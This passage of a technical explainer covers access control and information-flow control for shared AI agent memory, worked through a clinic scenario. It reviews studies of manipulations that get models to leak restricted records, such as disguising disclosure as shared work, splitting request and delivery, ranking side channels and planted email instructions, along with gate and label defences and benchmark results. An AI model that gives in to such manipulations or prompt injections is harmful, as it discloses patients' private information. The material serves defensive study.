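| Two older attacks | 3.4%, 3.6% | 1.9%, 3.0% | 1.2%, 1.7% |
| Disclosure as shared work | 31.8% | 52.2% | 51.8% |
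| Facts revealed by actions | 54.7% | 75.6% | 69.7% |
| Request and delivery in separate channels | 13.3% | 43.8% | 39.7% |
| Harmless tasks completed | 75.9% | 44.7% | 60.7% |

Improving the prompt against the older attacks made it worse against the new ones. The consent procedure begins only when the model identifies a request for information. If the model treats the task as helping with a shared document, it never checks identity or asks for consent. The earlier prompt's check was simpler but broader, which probably explains why it did better against the new attacks.

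Shim and colleagues argue that the "enforcement mechanism and the attack surface coincide". The requester writes much of the text that the model uses to decide whether a rule applies. Adding rules doesn't help if the requester can make the situation look like one the rules don't cover.

The models in the study are old or small, and stronger ones would probably recognise more of the manipulations. But the first manipulation also worked on models other than DeepSeek, leaking 59.2% of items with GPT-4.1-mini and 61.9% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The manipulation that relied on the agent's actions required the requester to be able to guess some of the facts already. The sister might be able to do this, since she may well suspect something about her brother's health.

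Training a model to resist injection may not help much, because these requests look like ordinary office work and contain no instruction to ignore the operator. The researchers' own defence, FlowSeal, moves the decision to run a check from the agent's prompt into code.

### Small miss rates over many requests

An operator might accept a model that leaks in response to only 1% of overreaching requests. That would be better than any result in *GateMem*. By the formula given earlier for repeated injections, the chance of at least one leak in 100 independent requests is:

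1 − (1 − 0.01)¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Here, though, a leak doesn't require an attacker. If relatives ask for slightly too much information twice a week, the clinic will receive about 100 such requests in a year. The table shows the chance of at least one leak at different miss rates.

| Miss rate for one request | 10 requests | 100 requests | 1,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
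| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 10.4% (GPT-5.4, full history, medical) | 67% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Real requests aren't independent, so the risk of a leak depends on how much they vary. Suppose that 1% of possible questions always cause a leak and the rest never do. An attacker who picks one question at random and repeats it 100 times has a 1% chance of success, while one who picks 100 questions at random has about a 63% chance. Both approaches have the same average miss rate and an expected total of one leak, but the repeated question would leak either all 100 times or never.

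Correlation therefore protects the clinic from a person who keeps asking the same thing, but much less from one who tries different approaches. Once someone finds a question that works, it may keep working.

The formula also assumes that the miss rate stays the same. An operator who measured the consent procedure against the older attacks would have estimated a rate of 2% or 3%, but the rate rose to between 44% and 76% when someone changed the attack. Adjusting the formula for correlation would not have predicted this increase.

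To keep the chance of any leak below 1% over 1,000 independent requests, the miss rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000. *GateMem* has too few medical questions to establish a rate that low. An assistant that passed all 192 overreaching questions could still have a true miss rate as high as 1.5%, at 95% confidence.

A wrong disclosure is also harder to correct than a wrong refusal. If the assistant wrongly refuses the pharmacist, she can phone the doctor, but if it tells the sister about the laboratory result, the clinic can't take the information back. It would be safer to let the model use its judgement only on records the requester is already allowed to see, where a mistake usually means an unhelpful answer. When the pharmacist needs a kidney result outside her scope, the model could draft a request for the doctor to approve, without having the result in its context.

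## Filtering memory by authenticated identity before the model sees it

An identity-bound gate keeps the laboratory result out of the model's context whenever the sister makes the request. Ordinary code identifies her from her login, and the model's output cannot change that identity. She may still trick the model, but it cannot disclose the result to her because the result is not in its context.

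### How the gate works

When the sister logs in, the clinic's application opens a session that records her identity. She asks what the blood test showed, and the model writes a call to the memory search tool. Before the call reaches the memory store, the application adds her identity from the session.

| Field | What the model writes | What reaches the store |
|---|---|---|
| Search text | potassium blood test | potassium blood test |
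| Requester | no such field | the sister, from her login |

The store selects the records that list the sister as a permitted reader, in this case only the appointment time, and then searches those. If she types that she is the doctor, the model may treat the claim as true and may include it in the search text. But the search text affects only the ranking, and her login still determines which records the store searches.

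The products that Gao and colleagues examined rely on the same principle, but they mostly assume a memory has one owner. The clinic needs a list of permitted readers on each record.

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, built a general version of this check for tools and web pages. Their code intercepts each call an agent makes, works out which permissions the call needs, and allows it only if a person has granted all of them. They assume that the agent may be malicious, but that the checking code and the granted permissions can be trusted.

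### What the gate guarantees

Imagine two versions of the clinic's memory that differ only in the laboratory result, which is high in one and normal in the other. If the gate works, the sister's question produces the same context in both. More generally, let M and M′ be two stores with the same records inside the scope of requester π, and let C(q, π, M) be the context that query q produces. The guarantee is:

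C(q, π, M) = C(q, π, M′)

If the restricted record is filtered out before the model sees it, the model's reply can't depend on that record, whatever q contains, so the operator doesn't need to estimate a miss rate. The same argument supports giving each user a separate store, but here it applies to a store that people share.

The equation holds only under these conditions:

- The login identifies the right person.
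- Neither the model nor any text it reads can change that identity.
- Every record has the right list of readers, and so does everything made from it, including summaries, which can easily lose their sources' permissions.
- Every route into the context passes through the gate, including files, tool results and old chat messages.
- The gate uses the permissions in force now.
- The model did not learn the record in training.

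*Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (Liu, 2026) proves a version of the guarantee under similar assumptions. The operator must trust the identities that messaging services supply, the code that matches them to people, the stored permissions and the history of each memory. Every route from memory to the model must also call the checking code. The proof holds even if the model, the search ranking and the stored text are all hostile.

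A memory gate cannot withhold records that a company has used to fine-tune its model. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, a position paper from Microsoft, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) propose giving such a model only to people who may read every document in its training data. At the clinic, a model for all three people could be trained only on appointment times, while one for the doctor and the pharmacist could also be trained on medication lists. Microsoft's Copilot Tuning looks for groups of people and sets of documents where everyone in the group may read every document in the set.

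The guarantee covers records, but people can sometimes infer a restricted fact from records they are allowed to read. If the medication list includes a drug that doctors prescribe for high potassium, the pharmacist can guess the laboratory result. Sharma and Grossman give the example of an agent that is allowed to read this week's calendar but not next week's, and can infer part of next week's schedule from an entry marked as weekly. They consider this outside what access control can enforce.

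The guarantee also doesn't cover where the agent sends a record the requester is allowed to read, and SPORE uses this gap to get past such gates.

### Filtering before or after the search

A store can find the best matches and then remove those the requester may not read, or it can search only the records the requester may read. Suppose the store holds 1,000 records, the requester may read 20 of them, and the search should return five to the agent. Suppose also that a record's relevance is unrelated to who may read it.

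| | Search, then filter | Filter, then search |
|---|---|---|
| Records in the search | 1,000 | 20 |
| Records returned, on average | 5 × 20/1,000 = 0.1 | 5 |
| Searches that return nothing | about 90% | none |

To return five records on average by filtering afterwards, the store would have to fetch the top 250.

In practice, relevance and permission are related. Late filtering loses little when the pharmacist asks about drugs, because she is allowed to read most of the closest matches, but it loses nearly all of them when the sister asks about a blood test, because she is allowed to read almost none.

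Liu compared both orders on 10,000 artificial group conversation histories. The software labelled each memory with the people present when it was recorded, and a memory could enter the context only if everyone now present was on its label. The table shows how much of the permitted evidence appeared in the top five results.

| Method | Permitted evidence found | Contexts with a forbidden record |
|---|---|---|
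| No permission check | 67.4% | 82% |
| Separate memory for each session | 74.0% | 0% |
| Search, keep the top 20, then filter | 97.2% | 0% |
| Filter, then search | 97.2% | 0% |

These figures measure the search alone, so they don't depend on gpt-5.6-luna, the model that wrote the answers. The last row covers 200,000 contexts from two separately built stores. The proof already implies a result of zero for that row, so the test mainly shows that no software bug broke the guarantee.

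More surprisingly, checking permissions made the search more useful. Without a check, other people's facts displaced relevant evidence from the results. On one type of question, adding eight similar facts about other people reduced the share of relevant evidence found from 97.4% to 61.6%. Filtering first kept it at 97.4%.

*GateMem*'s policy-aware retrieval, by contrast, withheld many records that people were entitled to. The labels probably explain much of the difference. Liu's labels came from the same program that generated the histories, so they were always correct, whereas *GateMem*'s permissions had to be picked out of ordinary conversation. A real clinic would have to put work into labeling its records accurately to get results like Liu's.

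The tie between the two orders also depends on the test. Liu's histories never had enough competing facts to fill the top 20, so late filtering lost nothing. But in the store of 1,000 records, the top 20 would contain 0.4 readable records on average.

Filtering first is harder in a large vector database. To save time, many of these databases follow links from one record to similar ones instead of comparing the query with every record. If the requester isn't allowed to read most of the linked records, the search can miss good matches. Liu's experiment ranked records by keywords instead of embeddings, so it doesn't show how much a vector database would miss.

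A system can also check permissions more than once. *The Right Memory in the Wrong Context* (2026) describes a design that limits the candidate memories before the search, then checks permissions again before assembling the prompt. Liu's software repeats its check before every call to the model, in case permissions have changed since the last call.

### What missing results reveal

If the assistant tells the sister that she may not see the laboratory result, she learns that there is one. Late filtering can reveal that restricted records exist even if the assistant never mentions them. Suppose she can read dozens of records and normally gets five results, but a search for "kidney failure" returns none. Five records that she can't read must have matched better than any she can. She could find out what her brother's records are about by searching for one diagnosis after another.

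So late filtering doesn't fully meet the guarantee above. It keeps restricted text out of the context, but restricted records still affect which results appear in it. If the system filters first, she gets five results for every search, as long as she is allowed to read at least five records.

A smaller leak can remain in the ranking. Keyword search usually gives rare words more weight. A simple formula for the weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of records in the index and n is the number that contain the word. In an index of 1,000 records, a word found in 20 of them has a weight of 3.9. The weight of "kidney" would be 6.2 if it appeared in two records and 1.6 if it appeared in 200. The sister could search for "kidney" together with a word whose weight she knows, and see which of her own records comes first. From this she could estimate roughly how often the clinic's other records mention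 kidneys.

One extra record would lower the weight only from 6.2 to 5.8, which hardly matters here. Liu's stores share these statistics between audiences, which creates a leak that the paper excludes from its guarantee. Keeping separate statistics for each audience would prevent it.

The assistant should give the same reply whether a record is hidden or doesn't exist, such as that it found nothing in the records available to this person. It shouldn't say that no result exists, because that could be false, and a pharmacist who believed it might choose the wrong dose. OpenClaw's *Multi-user mode* page describes similar behaviour for lists of the sessions people are watching, which omit hidden entries "without counts or placeholders".

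### AWS namespaces

AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* is guidance for developers who use Amazon's memory service for agents. The service divides memory into namespaces, which work much like folders. A namespace's name can include a placeholder for the user or session, which the service fills in when the agent makes a call. Access rules attached to the agent's role limit which namespaces the agent can reach, so the service refuses a badly constructed name that falls outside those namespaces.

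AWS recommends a separate role for each agent, which protects one agent's memory from another. But the clinic has one assistant for everybody, and its role would need access to every user's namespace. The rules would therefore allow access to the doctor's namespace during the sister's session, and only the code that fills in the user's identifier would prevent that. For a second layer of protection between users, the clinic would need credentials that also identify the requester.

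AWS accepts shared namespaces if the developer creates them deliberately. The clinic could have one for all three people, one for the doctor and the pharmacist, and one for the doctor alone. This works well when the same few groups recur. But three people can form seven groups of readers, and 15 people, the average in a *GateMem* episode, can form 32,767. A clinic with many exceptions would be better off with a list of readers on each record.

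AWS also recommends alarms for attempts to reach another namespace. A blocked attempt may be the first sign that someone is testing the gate, although an alarm doesn't itself stop a disclosure.

### Permissions that change over time

Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, designed a shared memory for several users and several agents. Each record keeps a list of the agents that helped create it and the resources they used, such as a database. When user *u* asks agent *a* something at time *t*, the agent may draw on these records:

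M(u, a, t) = { m : A(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and R(m) ⊆ R(a, t) }

A(m) and R(m) are the sets of agents and resources that contributed to record *m*. A(u, t) is the set of agents user *u* may call at time *t*, and R(a, t) is the set of resources agent *a* may use at that time. The software applies the rule again on every request, so withdrawing a permission also hides older records that depended on it.

The researchers tested this with GPT-4o, five users and five collections of scientific papers, granting access step by step and then withdrawing it. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and collections they had permission to use. In a separate test where half the questions overlapped between users, shared memory cut calls to outside resources by up to 61% compared with isolated memory.

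The permissions test had no attacker. It tracked which agents and collections people used, but not whether an answer disclosed a restricted fact. In these experiments, GPT-4o also rewrote or redacted records before saving them, and Rezazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that a language model doing this can occasionally break the policy.

The rule itself would fail at the clinic because it compares a record's resources with the agent's rights, not the user's. The sister may call the assistant, and the assistant may use the laboratory system, so a shared record of the result passes both tests. The doctor could save the result in her private memory instead, but a medication list stored that way would be hidden from the pharmacist. The clinic would need a separate agent for each role, or an extra check on the requester's own rights.

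### The ClawMMU design

*ClawMMU* (Hu, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2026) proposes labels that stay with a memory wherever it goes. Each label records the memory's owner, the tasks and sessions that may use it, its sources, and how much authority it has. Code checks the label when content enters the context, is stored or retrieved, or influences a tool call. The name refers to the memory management unit, the hardware that checks a program's permissions whenever it accesses a computer's memory.

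The researchers published the design in October 2026 and haven't built it yet, so there are no test results or overhead measurements. They plan to measure how often attacks succeed, how much delay the checks add, and how often the owner has to approve an action.

By default, each ClawMMU context serves one owner and one scope, so the doctor's private notes would stay out of other people's tasks. A summary could be used only in contexts where all its sources could be used. However, ClawMMU's main aim is to stop untrusted text from gaining authority or triggering actions, and Hu and colleagues state that it doesn't guarantee the confidentiality of content the model can read.

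### Wrong identities and shared credentials

A gate fails if the model can choose the identity. Some search tools have a field for the user's identifier and let the model fill it in. The sister's messages or instructions in a malicious email could then lead the model to enter the doctor's identifier. Developers should remove the field or overwrite the model's entry with the authenticated user's identifier.

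Identity checks can also fail before the model is involved. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) examined 35 security advisories about the code that connects OpenClaw to messaging platforms. In 13, people could bypass a list of approved senders because the code relied on identity details that can change on the platform. In another 10, the code failed to verify where an incoming request came from. These flaws affected who could talk to the agent, but a memory filter that relied on the same details would have the same weakness.

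A session identifier doesn't prove who someone is. OpenClaw warns that its session key only selects a conversation and doesn't authorise anyone to read it.

Many applications connect to their database with a single service credential that can read everything. The application is supposed to limit every search to records the requester may see, but if a developer forgets this in one place, that search returns everyone's records. It is safer for the database itself to require a short-lived credential that names the requester. A search sent without that credential would return nothing, and somebody would probably notice the mistake and fix it.

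### Routes around the gate

An identity check on the search tool is little use if the agent can open the file where its memory is stored. The agent might also read old transcripts, or write code that queries the database directly, as MEXTRA's medical agent could. All of these routes need the same check.

*OpenClaw session tool visibility hardening and Telegram webhook secret fallback* (2026), an entry in OSV, a public database of software flaws, describes shared OpenClaw deployments in which tools for listing, reading and messaging sessions could reach more conversations than some operators had intended. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* now describes a stricter arrangement, in which the tools that open a transcript check its visibility on every request, even if a memory search has already returned a snippet from it.

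Caches are easy to overlook. An application may save time by caching recent answers and reusing them when someone asks the same question. If the doctor asks what the blood test showed and the sister later asks in the same words, a cache that matches only the wording gives her the answer produced for the doctor. The cache should reuse an answer only if the new requester may read every record used to produce it.

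### Late revocation

If the doctor withdraws the pharmacist's access to the medication list, the change takes effect in Liu's design at the next call to the model. A call in progress continues with the old permissions because the model has already received the list. The list may also remain in the recent chat messages that the application sends with each call, so those messages need permissions too.

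Copies are harder to deal with because nobody may know where they all are. ClawMMU would give every source a counter that starts at zero and goes up by one when the owner revokes or corrects the source. A summary stores the values of all its sources' counters at the time it is written. If the software later retrieves the summary and finds that a source's counter has gone up, it no longer trusts the summary's stored label. This also works for copies in caches, search indexes and saved checkpoints, as long as the software checks the counters whenever it uses a copy.

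The counters as described cover sources that an owner withdraws from everyone. The pharmacist has lost access but the doctor has not, so to handle this case the clinic would also have to look up who can currently read each source.

Lin and colleagues propose a test for late revocation. The tester runs the same history three times. A collaborator keeps access in one run, loses it in another, and loses and regains it in the third. The tester then compares what the search returned, what reached the model and what the assistant disclosed to find where the old permission still applied.

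### Agents that act for someone else

Suppose the clinic also has a reporting agent that can read every record. If the assistant passes the sister's question to it, the confused deputy problem recurs, because the reporting agent searches with its own access rights and sends back the laboratory result.

The solution is to pass the requester's identity along the chain in a form the agents can't alter. The store should then release only records that the requester and every agent in the chain may read:

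scope(request) = scope(requester) ∩ scope(assistant) ∩ scope(reporting agent)

This leaves the sister with access to only the appointment time, even if both agents may read everything, and adding an agent to the chain can never give her more access.

Sometimes the point of delegating is to use the other agent's wider access. For example, an agent might count free appointment slots using diaries that the sister is not allowed to read. Someone at the clinic should approve the release of that particular output, and the agent should return only the number of slots.

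### Conversations with several people

When several people will read the reply, checking the requester isn't enough. If the doctor asks about the laboratory result in a group chat that includes the sister, the doctor's identity is genuine and she has every right to the answer, but the sister would read it too. A record is safe to use only if everyone in the conversation may know it:

safe scope = scope(person 1) ∩ … ∩ scope(person n)

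For the doctor and the sister, this gives:

{appointment time, medication list, laboratory result} ∩ {appointment time} = {appointment time}

The doctor therefore gets less from the assistant in the group than she would alone. The assistant could offer to answer her privately. If it can't identify someone in the group, it should use only public records, as Liu's software does.

Liu's rule is stricter than the intersection in one respect. Suppose the doctor has approved a record for a conversation with the pharmacist, and separately for one with the sister. Both may read the record, so it is in the intersection, but Liu's software would still keep it out of a conversation with all three because no single approval covers everyone. That seems sensible for health information, since the pharmacist could otherwise learn that the sister knows something.

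Bhatt and colleagues apply the same principle to everyone who will receive the output. For an email, that includes anyone copied in, and for a shared document, everyone with read access. If the doctor asks for a draft reply to the sister, the assistant should search only records that both of them are allowed to read, even though only the doctor is using it. The model would then have no restricted memory to disclose if the sister's email contained a hidden instruction.

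If a reply needs a restricted record, Bhatt and colleagues want the software to ask for the user's consent before the model reads the record. They show that a model can hide a confidential number in an innocent-looking detail of a draft email, so a doctor could approve the email without noticing the leak.

The rule could leave the assistant with very little memory to use in a document that a whole company can read. It also requires the software to know the recipients in advance, which is difficult when the agent chooses them as it works.

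### Newcomers who can read the history

Suppose the sister joins an existing group.

| Day | People in the group | Safe scope |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | doctor, pharmacist | appointment time, medication list |
| Tuesday | doctor, pharmacist, sister | appointment time |

On Monday, the assistant properly discusses the medication list. On Tuesday, the gate removes the list from memory searches, but Monday's messages are still in the chat. If the platform shows newcomers the history, the sister can scroll up and read the list. If it doesn't, even a request to summarise the discussion may lead the assistant to disclose the list, because applications usually include recent messages in the context.

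The application can prevent the assistant's disclosure by treating each message as a record that only the people present at the time may read, but it can't stop the sister from scrolling up. If newcomers can always read the history, the audience for Monday's messages includes everyone who joins later, and nobody knows on Monday who that will be. To be completely safe, the assistant would have to use only information that any possible newcomer may know, and there might not be any.

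Starting a new conversation when someone joins is more practical. Otherwise, the doctor should treat the invitation as a decision to release the whole history, and check its contents before adding anyone.

### Group memory in Claude Tag

Claude Tag, Anthropic's assistant for team chats, keeps memory by channel. Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* describes the rules for the public beta.

| Where Claude is working | What it reads | Where it saves |
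|---|---|---|
| Public channel | Memory shared across the workspace | The workspace store |
| Private channel | That channel's memory and the workspace's | That channel's own store |

This approximates the intersection rule if everyone in a channel has the same rights. The clinic could create one private channel for the doctor and the pharmacist and another for all three. Memory from the first channel would then not be available in the second.

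New members are the weak point because anyone in a channel can read and change its memory. A person who joins a private channel therefore gains access to whatever Claude saved there earlier. Anthropic is more cautious when a private channel becomes public, and new sessions no longer read the memory Claude saved while the channel was private.

Private channels are also meant to read workspace memory, which people in public channels can change. Someone could therefore plant an instruction in a public channel that Claude later reads in a private one, and the separation between channels wouldn't stop this.

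### Group memory in OpenClaw

OpenClaw can recall material from an agent's other private conversations, and on personal setups it does so by default. Groups and channels are excluded, so the recall feature doesn't bring private conversations into a group chat or group messages into a private one. This rule is simpler than working out everyone's permissions and much harder to get wrong, but it leaves the assistant less informed in groups.

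The rules for MEMORY.md, the file of long-term notes, are less clear. OpenClaw's *The main session* says that every fresh session loads the file, but elsewhere OpenClaw limits it to the main private session. One set of OpenClaw's instructions to the model also forbids loading the file in group chats, but this is a model-judged gate. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list a fix that keeps "private root memory" out of shared chats. This suggests that the software now enforces at least part of the rule, and that private notes could reach shared chats before the fix.

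Excluding groups from automatic recall doesn't block other ways of reaching private conversations. Someone in a group could ask an agent without a sandbox to use its session tools to look up a private conversation that recall would have left out. Operators can narrow what these tools can reach, but they have to change the setting themselves.

By default, OpenClaw also puts direct messages from all senders into one main session, which suits an agent with a single user. *Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a hypothetical shared laboratory where one student asks the agent to remember a medical appointment on Friday afternoon, and another later asks who is free on Friday. The first student's private information could affect the answer even though no one has attacked the agent. OpenClaw advises operators to give each sender a separate session if several people can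 message the agent, and its security audit recommends this when it detects more than one sender.

Even then, in multi-user mode, the creator of a session or an administrator can open an old conversation to new readers by turning on public access. Anyone with the link can then read existing and future messages without signing in. Turning public access off stops further anonymous reading, but it doesn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

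## Controlling where information goes after it has been retrieved

A doctor who asks about a laboratory result should get it, so an identity-bound gate lets the record into the context. If a supplier's email contains an instruction to copy the result into a web address, the gate can't stop the agent from following that instruction. To prevent that, software has to check what leaves the agent as well as what enters it. Information-flow control does this by labelling data with the people who may receive it and checking every output against the labels.

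### Labels on records and on the context

Each record has a set of permitted readers. The context also has a set, readers(context), which starts out as everybody. Each time the agent reads a record, the software removes from readers(context) anyone who isn't permitted to read that record, just as it would limit a summary of several records to people permitted to read all of them.

Before the agent replies or calls a tool, ordinary code works out who would receive the output. It lets the output through only if:

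recipients ⊆ readers(context)

Suppose the doctor asks the assistant to look up the next appointment, check the potassium result, and then message the sister with the appointment time.

| What the agent has read | Who may receive its output |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Everyone |
| Appointment time | Doctor, pharmacist, sister |
| Appointment time and laboratory result | Doctor |

The last row blocks the attack in the supplier's email, because whoever runs the web server isn't the doctor. This works even if the model follows the email's instructions exactly, since the model takes no part in the check. But the same row also blocks the message to the sister, who is entitled to know the time, and it prevents the assistant from booking a follow-up, because the booking company isn't the doctor.

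The software over-blocks because it can't determine which parts of the context influenced a sentence and therefore treats every sentence as if it contained the laboratory result.

Reader labels limit who can learn a record's contents, even when an attack succeeds. Many designs add a second label that records whether data came from a trusted source. This trust label limits what an outsider's text can make the agent do. For example, an agent that has read an outsider's email may lose the ability to make a payment.

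### How over-blocking spreads

The order of the work matters. If the assistant messages the sister before it checks the result, the message goes through.

Suppose a job takes 20 tool calls and one of them, at a random point, reads a restricted record. On average, 10.5 calls run with the restrictive label, counting the call that read the record. If the job is split among five agents that have separate contexts, make four calls each and share nothing, the average falls to 2.5. Separate contexts are therefore the simplest remedy. The clinic could use one context for the doctor's questions and another, which reads only appointments, for messages to the sister.

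Agents that work on the same job usually have to share data, and labels spread when they do. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated this without language models, using thousands of randomly generated tasks of up to 20 tool calls. Any agent that handled labelled data kept the label, even if it only passed the data on. With five working agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the proportion of calls under the restrictive label was about 5 percentage points higher when everything went through a central agent than when the agents were linked directly.

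Adding agents reduced over-blocking, as did giving the sensitive tools to only a few of them. But the operator has to monitor every direct link between agents, and the number of possible links grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with 20. No arrangement eliminated over-blocking, which is unsurprising because nothing in the simulation could remove a label. Gregory and colleagues counted calls that a policy might block, not tasks that failed, so their figures don't measure how much work a real clinic would lose.

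### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that reduces over-blocking by keeping restricted values out of the main model's context. When a tool returns a value with a more restrictive label than the context's, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, and code checks the variable's own label before the call runs. At the clinic, the assistant could still message the sister about Thursday, because the laboratory result would be in a variable and not in the context.

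Sometimes the main model needs information about a hidden value before it can continue. FIDES can then have a second model, which has no tools, read the value and answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no. The answer's label also records the format, so the operator can write a policy that releases a yes or no but blocks free text. A yes-or-no format protects the main model well because an instruction in a hostile email can't fit into the answer. But it protects the patient's privacy much less, because the answer can still reveal whether their potassium is high.

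Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents do office, travel, banking and messaging tasks while reading text that may contain injected instructions. The agents ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The attack counts exclude cases the researchers thought the benchmark had scored incorrectly. The last column is a simple average across the four kinds of task when no attack was made.

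| Agent | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no label checks | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent, label checks | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES, label checks | 0 | 50% |

The checks stopped every attack but also halved what the ordinary agent could do. Hiding values recovered only 8 points of the loss. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points, mostly because o1 handled variables better. Current models would probably do better still, but some tasks would remain impossible, such as safely following the instructions in an untrusted file.

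The test favored FIDES because the researchers marked data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, while a real operator doesn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The experiment also hid values based only on their trust labels, not their reader labels, so it provides little evidence about over-blocking like the clinic's.

FIDES as described checks tool calls but treats the reply to the user as harmless. That makes sense for an assistant with one owner, but at the clinic the reply may go to the sister. It therefore needs the same check, which Costa and colleagues explain how to add.

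### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in the same year, goes further by fixing the plan before the agent reads anything untrusted. According to *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), a privileged model turns the user's request into a program. A quarantined model interprets emails and web pages while the program runs, but it has no tools and can't change the program. Each value carries a record of where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has a policy that checks this record before a call.

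This design should over-block less because the program handles values separately. One line can fetch the laboratory result and another the appointment time, so the time keeps its own set of permitted readers. But the guarantee depends on someone writing a correct policy for every tool, as Girrens and Wang point out.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks on AgentDojo with comparable task performance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) puts task completion at 67% but doesn't name the model. It mainly discusses what a company would need before using CaMeL, including a central way to maintain hundreds of tool policies and a check on the agent's final response to the user.

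Much of the later work tries to track information more finely. Costa and colleagues mention a method that finds which inputs influenced a response and regenerates the response from those inputs alone, so that the new response can carry a less restrictive label. *GIF* (2026) estimates how strongly each word fragment in an output depends on labelled fragments earlier in the context. A low estimate is weaker evidence that an output doesn't reveal a secret than generating the output from a context that never held the secret, because the estimate can be wrong.

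### SPA and memory that outlasts a request

AgentDojo resets the agent after every task, so it can't test what happens when a result from one task comes back in a later one. SPA, which Girrens and Wang published in August 2026, extends flow control to that case.

For each request, a model writes a complete plan before any tool runs. The plan can contain only six kinds of step: fetching a stored result, calling a tool, having a quarantined model process text, showing something to the user, branching and looping. Code then works out the label of every value in the plan and rejects the plan if any tool call would break the rules. A step inside a branch inherits the condition's label, so if a plan messages the sister only when the potassium is high, the message counts as restricted whatever it contains.

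SPA stores results along with their labels. When the user makes another request, the planning model receives a description of each stored result but not the result itself. SPA retrieves the result only when the plan runs, with its original label still attached. This prevents summaries and saved notes from losing their permissions, provided that the original label was correct.

Girrens and Wang tested SPA on gpt-5.4-nano using AgentDojo and their own version of it, which splits each of the 97 tasks into several requests.

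| Test | Flow checks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Off | 0.4% | 53.0% |
| One request | On | 0.0% | 29.0% |
| Several requests | Off | 0.3% | 62.5% |
| Several requests | On | 0.2% | 35.3% |

Nearly all the protection in this test came from planning first. In the one-request test, the flow checks stopped the 4 attacks out of 949 that still succeeded, but lowered usefulness by 24 points. The 0.2% attack success rate may not reflect any real successes, because the benchmark counted two runs as successful attacks even though SPA had rejected the plan.

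Even so, the test is weak evidence about delayed attacks. When Girrens and Wang turned off the flow checks and let the planning model read stored values directly, which should be dangerous, attacks succeeded only 0.6% of the time. The attacks targeted tool output rather than memory, and the researchers say future work needs attacks designed to persist.

The trust labels also caused most of the loss of usefulness. About half of the one-request runs with flow checks ended because the plan failed a check, typically because it used a tool's untrusted output in an action that required trusted data. A clinic that adopted only reader labels might lose much less usefulness, or might fail at different tasks.

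SPA assumes that the user's request is trustworthy and that the operator has set the labels and tool policies correctly. The sister's direct attempts are therefore outside its threat model. SPA would still check the reply to her and replace a forbidden item with a redaction marker, as long as the clinic set the rule for each person who logs in. However, she could infer from the marker that something had been withheld.

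### AgentKernel and wrong labels

Giving a whole session one label is safe but restricts more than necessary. *AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a session that contains a user's preference, a private email and a web excerpt. A single label would mark all three as both secret and untrusted.

AgentKernel would label each memory separately. It splits the conversation into segments with known sources, works out which segments support each new memory, and gives the memory the least restrictive label that those segments allow. Memories stay private to one agent unless someone explicitly shares them. Zou and colleagues support the design with a security analysis rather than an experiment.

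Software that labels each memory according to its sources may miss a source and label the memory too loosely if an attacker writes text that blurs where one source ends and another begins. A single label for the whole session can't fail in this way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes how finely to label as an unsolved challenge, because a model mixes everything in its context. A clinic could reasonably use fine labels for appointments and preferences, but give a new memory the strictest label in the session whenever the session included a laboratory result.

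Labels can also be wrong from the start. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although people may have shared the email more widely. Wrongly including a reader is worse than leaving one out. If the doctor once sent a result to the wrong address, this method would treat the owner of that address as a permitted reader, and every later check would allow the result to be sent there again.

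Operators are likely to hear only about labels that are too strict, because the pharmacist complains when the assistant won't help. If a label is too loose, the assistant works smoothly and nobody has a reason to check it. It would help to default to strict labels and regularly audit a sample of the permissive ones.

### Approved releases

Even accurate labels block some disclosures that should happen. The pharmacist may need a kidney result to work out a dose, but careful tracking won't add her to the result's list of permitted readers. Declassification allows such exceptions, so it matters who or what approves them.

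*Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release of information to one sender, one destination, the exact content and the versions of the records behind it, and allows it only once. A model may veto a release or refer it to a person, but can't approve one. At worst, tricking that model removes one protection, and the other checks still apply. *SafeFlow* (2026), a design for teams of agents, holds back a risky output until explicit evidence shows that it meets the release conditions. An unfamiliar label also keeps the output on hold.

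The clinic could use a fixed rule to allow some releases, such as sending the date and time from an appointment record to anyone on that record's list. Code can copy those two fields directly from the record, so no model has to judge whether the message is safe.

### FlowSeal

In FlowSeal, a model can approve the release of information but does not see the conversation. Shim and colleagues built it to resist attacks they had devised themselves, which disguised disclosures as ordinary office work and got past a strict privacy prompt.

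Code intercepts every call that would write or share something. It allows calls to trusted recipients and rejects calls to those on a blocked list. For anyone else, a separate model compares the proposed output with the protected records that the recipient isn't allowed to see, and outputs either "safe" or "blocked". The requester can't argue with this model because it isn't given the conversation. The agent also doesn't have to recognise that a privacy question has come up, which was the step the manipulations exploited.

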